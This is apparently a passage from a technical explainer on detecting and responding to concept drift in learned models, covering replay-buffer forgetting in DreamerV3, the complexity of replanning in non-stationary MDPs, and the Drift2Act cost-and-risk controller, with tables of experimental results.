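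When drift recurs, the system can recall a stored model of an earlier regime, as MBCD does with its library of networks. Recognising a wet floor whose slip probability is already known to be 0.05 takes about 566 crossings, compared with 7,300 to estimate that probability from scratch. After a false alarm, the robot would use the wet-floor model on a dry floor for about 760 crossings, until an equally strict test reversed the decision. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because the robot would use dry-floor probabilities on a wet floor.

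| Response | Drift that suits it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from nothing | Sudden and severe, affecting most transitions | The whole log |
| Forget gradually | Continuous | None, but the estimate is always less precise |
| Reset changed transitions | Sudden and local | The records of one transition |
| Recall a stored model | Recurring | The wrong regime's probabilities until the test switches back |

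### An experiment on keeping old records

Mahmood and colleagues compare several of these choices on a simulated radio link. In each time slot, the transmitter needs an upper bound on interference in the next slot so it can reserve enough capacity. The bound should hold in 99 per cent of slots. Their model divides interference into 15 levels and estimates what is likely to follow each level.

The table shows the share of slots in which the bound held, averaged over 100 runs of 20,000 slots. In the last two columns, an alarm also redraws the boundaries between the levels to fit recent data.

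| Conditions | Never re-estimate | Keep all records, original levels | New levels, discard old records | New levels, keep the latest 1,000 records per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 96.5% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| Number of interfering devices doubles | 74.6% | 98.5% | 97.5% | 98.6% |
| Interference gradually triples | 59.4% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 97.3% |
| Interference triples, returns to normal, then triples again | 65.1% | 98.1% | 96.8% | 98.3% |

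In the first row's scenario nothing changed, so the detector's alarms, about five per run, were all false. Discarding the old records after each alarm raised the share of slots in which the bound failed from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. With the capped memory that share stayed at 1.3 per cent, and the transmitter needed about 0.4 per cent more radio capacity than with all records to achieve the same reliability. In the five scenarios that shifted the interference levels, the capped memory used 6 to 13 per cent less radio capacity than keeping all records with the original levels.

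Old records help here because the bound depends on rare high values, and the original training set of 1,000 slots has only about two per level. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that old low readings can make the bound too low after interference rises.

The same policy would be less safe at the junction. At a typical alarm, the latest 1,000 crossings would include about 434 from the sound floor, so the estimated slip probability would be 0.037 instead of 0.05. However, the cap does guarantee that all old records eventually disappear. In the scenario where half of the interfering devices left, the old records were gone after 923 visits to a level. Without a cap, they still made up 43 per cent of the memory after 2,000 visits.

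Recalling stored levels would help when conditions return to normal. During that period, the capped version reserved 39 per cent more capacity than a transmitter given the interference in advance, while the version that had kept the original levels reserved 28 per cent more. Mahmood and colleagues leave recall to future work.

### Forgetting in a world model

A neural network has no separate rows to reset, but engineers can control which data it trains on. Yang (2026) tests this in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* with DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. The world model learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions. After a sudden change, most of those transitions come from the old dynamics.

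The detection signal is a KL divergence that DreamerV3 already computes during training. It compares the internal state that the model predicts with the one it infers after seeing the next observation. Yang standardises this value using the mean and standard deviation of the previous 100 values, which gives a score z, and applies a form of CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5),

with an alarm when S exceeds 8. The reference values move forward with time so that ordinary learning does not trigger alarms. As with other moving references, slow wear could therefore escape detection, and Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

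After a change, the method cuts the replay buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000 and keeps the network's weights. At first, most of those 10,000 predate the change, but new data replace them within about 10,000 frames of simulation. Yang compares this method with continuing to train on the full buffer, and with an approach modelled on MBCD that keeps the data but replaces the part of the network that predicts dynamics with an untrained one.

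The task is to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. The table gives the average reward per episode over three runs.

| Change | Frames since the change | Keep everything | Replace the dynamics model | Forget old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubles | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubles | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halves | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
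| Motor strength halves | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Performance recovers faster after forgetting old data than after replacing the dynamics model, but both methods reach about the same final level. Neither restores the original performance of around 900, which may be impossible under doubled gravity.

In these comparisons, the response begins at the known moment of change. Yang also ran the full method with the detector, but only for doubled gravity. The alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, and the later reward was again about 200 higher than with the full buffer. None of the three runs had a false alarm. But the detector receives one value every 100 frames, so if these runs had the same 40,000 frames before the change as the main comparison, it tested only about 1,000 values across all three, which is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

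Discarding old data did harm after a milder change. When gravity rose by half, the robot that kept all its data recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded old data reached only about 716. A false alarm is the extreme case, since all the discarded data are still valid. Yang suggests discarding more data after larger changes, but has not tested this.

### The cost of replanning

Even a perfect new estimate is of little use until the planner has recalculated its values. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, study how much work this takes after the smallest possible change, in which some probability moves from one next state to another for a single state-action pair. For an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps, they prove that keeping even a rough estimate of the best achievable reward up to date takes nearly

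S × A × H

operations per change in the worst case, averaged over a long series of changes. There is therefore no general shortcut that is much faster than starting again.

The proof depends on the *strong exponential time hypothesis*, a widely accepted conjecture that no algorithm for a standard logic problem is much faster than trying every possible answer. If it is true, then given two collections of n sets each, deciding whether any set in the second lies inside a set in the first takes roughly as long as checking all n² pairs. Papadimitriou and Peng encode the first collection in an MDP, where choosing a set leads to its elements, then change the transitions so that only the elements of one set from the second collection lead to a reward. The best achievable reward is much higher if some set in the first collection contains all of those elements. Repeating this for every set in the second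 collection solves the whole problem, so very fast updates would contradict the conjecture.

This limit matters little for a table of moderate size. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, S × A × H is a billion, and a modern computer can finish a calculation of that size long before a robot can make 7,300 crossings. The limit matters when there are too many states to list. It also describes the worst case, whereas wear at one junction may affect only a few routes. Adding a new action is easier. Papadimitriou and Peng show that the time for this update depends on the number of steps and the required accuracy, but does not grow in proportion to the number of states.

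### Choosing a response by cost and risk

Re-estimation is only one possible response to an alarm. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes Drift2Act, a controller that chooses among several. It assigns a cost of 0.2 units to recalibrating the model's confidence, 0.3 to handing cases to a person, 1 to a quick adaptation, 1.5 to returning to an earlier version and 12 to retraining. It also assigns a cost of 0.05 to each correct answer, or *label*, that it requests for a recent case.

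The controller first estimates the probability of each type of drift from unlabelled data. It then uses a labelled random sample of recent cases to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is below a set limit, the controller considers the actions that need few resources and chooses the one with the best balance of expected benefit and resources used. If it is above the limit, the controller hands cases to a person and schedules either retraining or a return to an earlier version.

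Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on image classifiers, with an error limit of 20 per cent and labels that arrived 50 steps late. The table gives results for tissue images from a series of hospitals.

| Method | Total cost | Safety violations | Recovery time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Continuous adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
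| Controller without the risk bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Controller with the risk bound | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The risk bound raised the controller's cost by about a third and eliminated the violations. The full controller was also run on two other image streams, with one violation on the first and none on the second.

Some of these actions would work differently for a transition model. Returning to an earlier version helps if a bad update caused the problem or old conditions have come back, but it would not help at the junction, where every earlier model also predates the wear. Labels are also harder to obtain, because the outcome of an action is known only if the system takes it, whereas a person can label any stored image.

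A strict risk limit also needs far more labels. A one-sided Hoeffding bound needs about 150 labels, which would cost 7.5 units, to show that an error rate of 10 per cent is below a limit of 20 per cent. It needs about 10,400 crossings to show that a resurfaced junction's slip probability of 0.02 is below the tolerable 0.032, while an exact binomial interval needs about 650.
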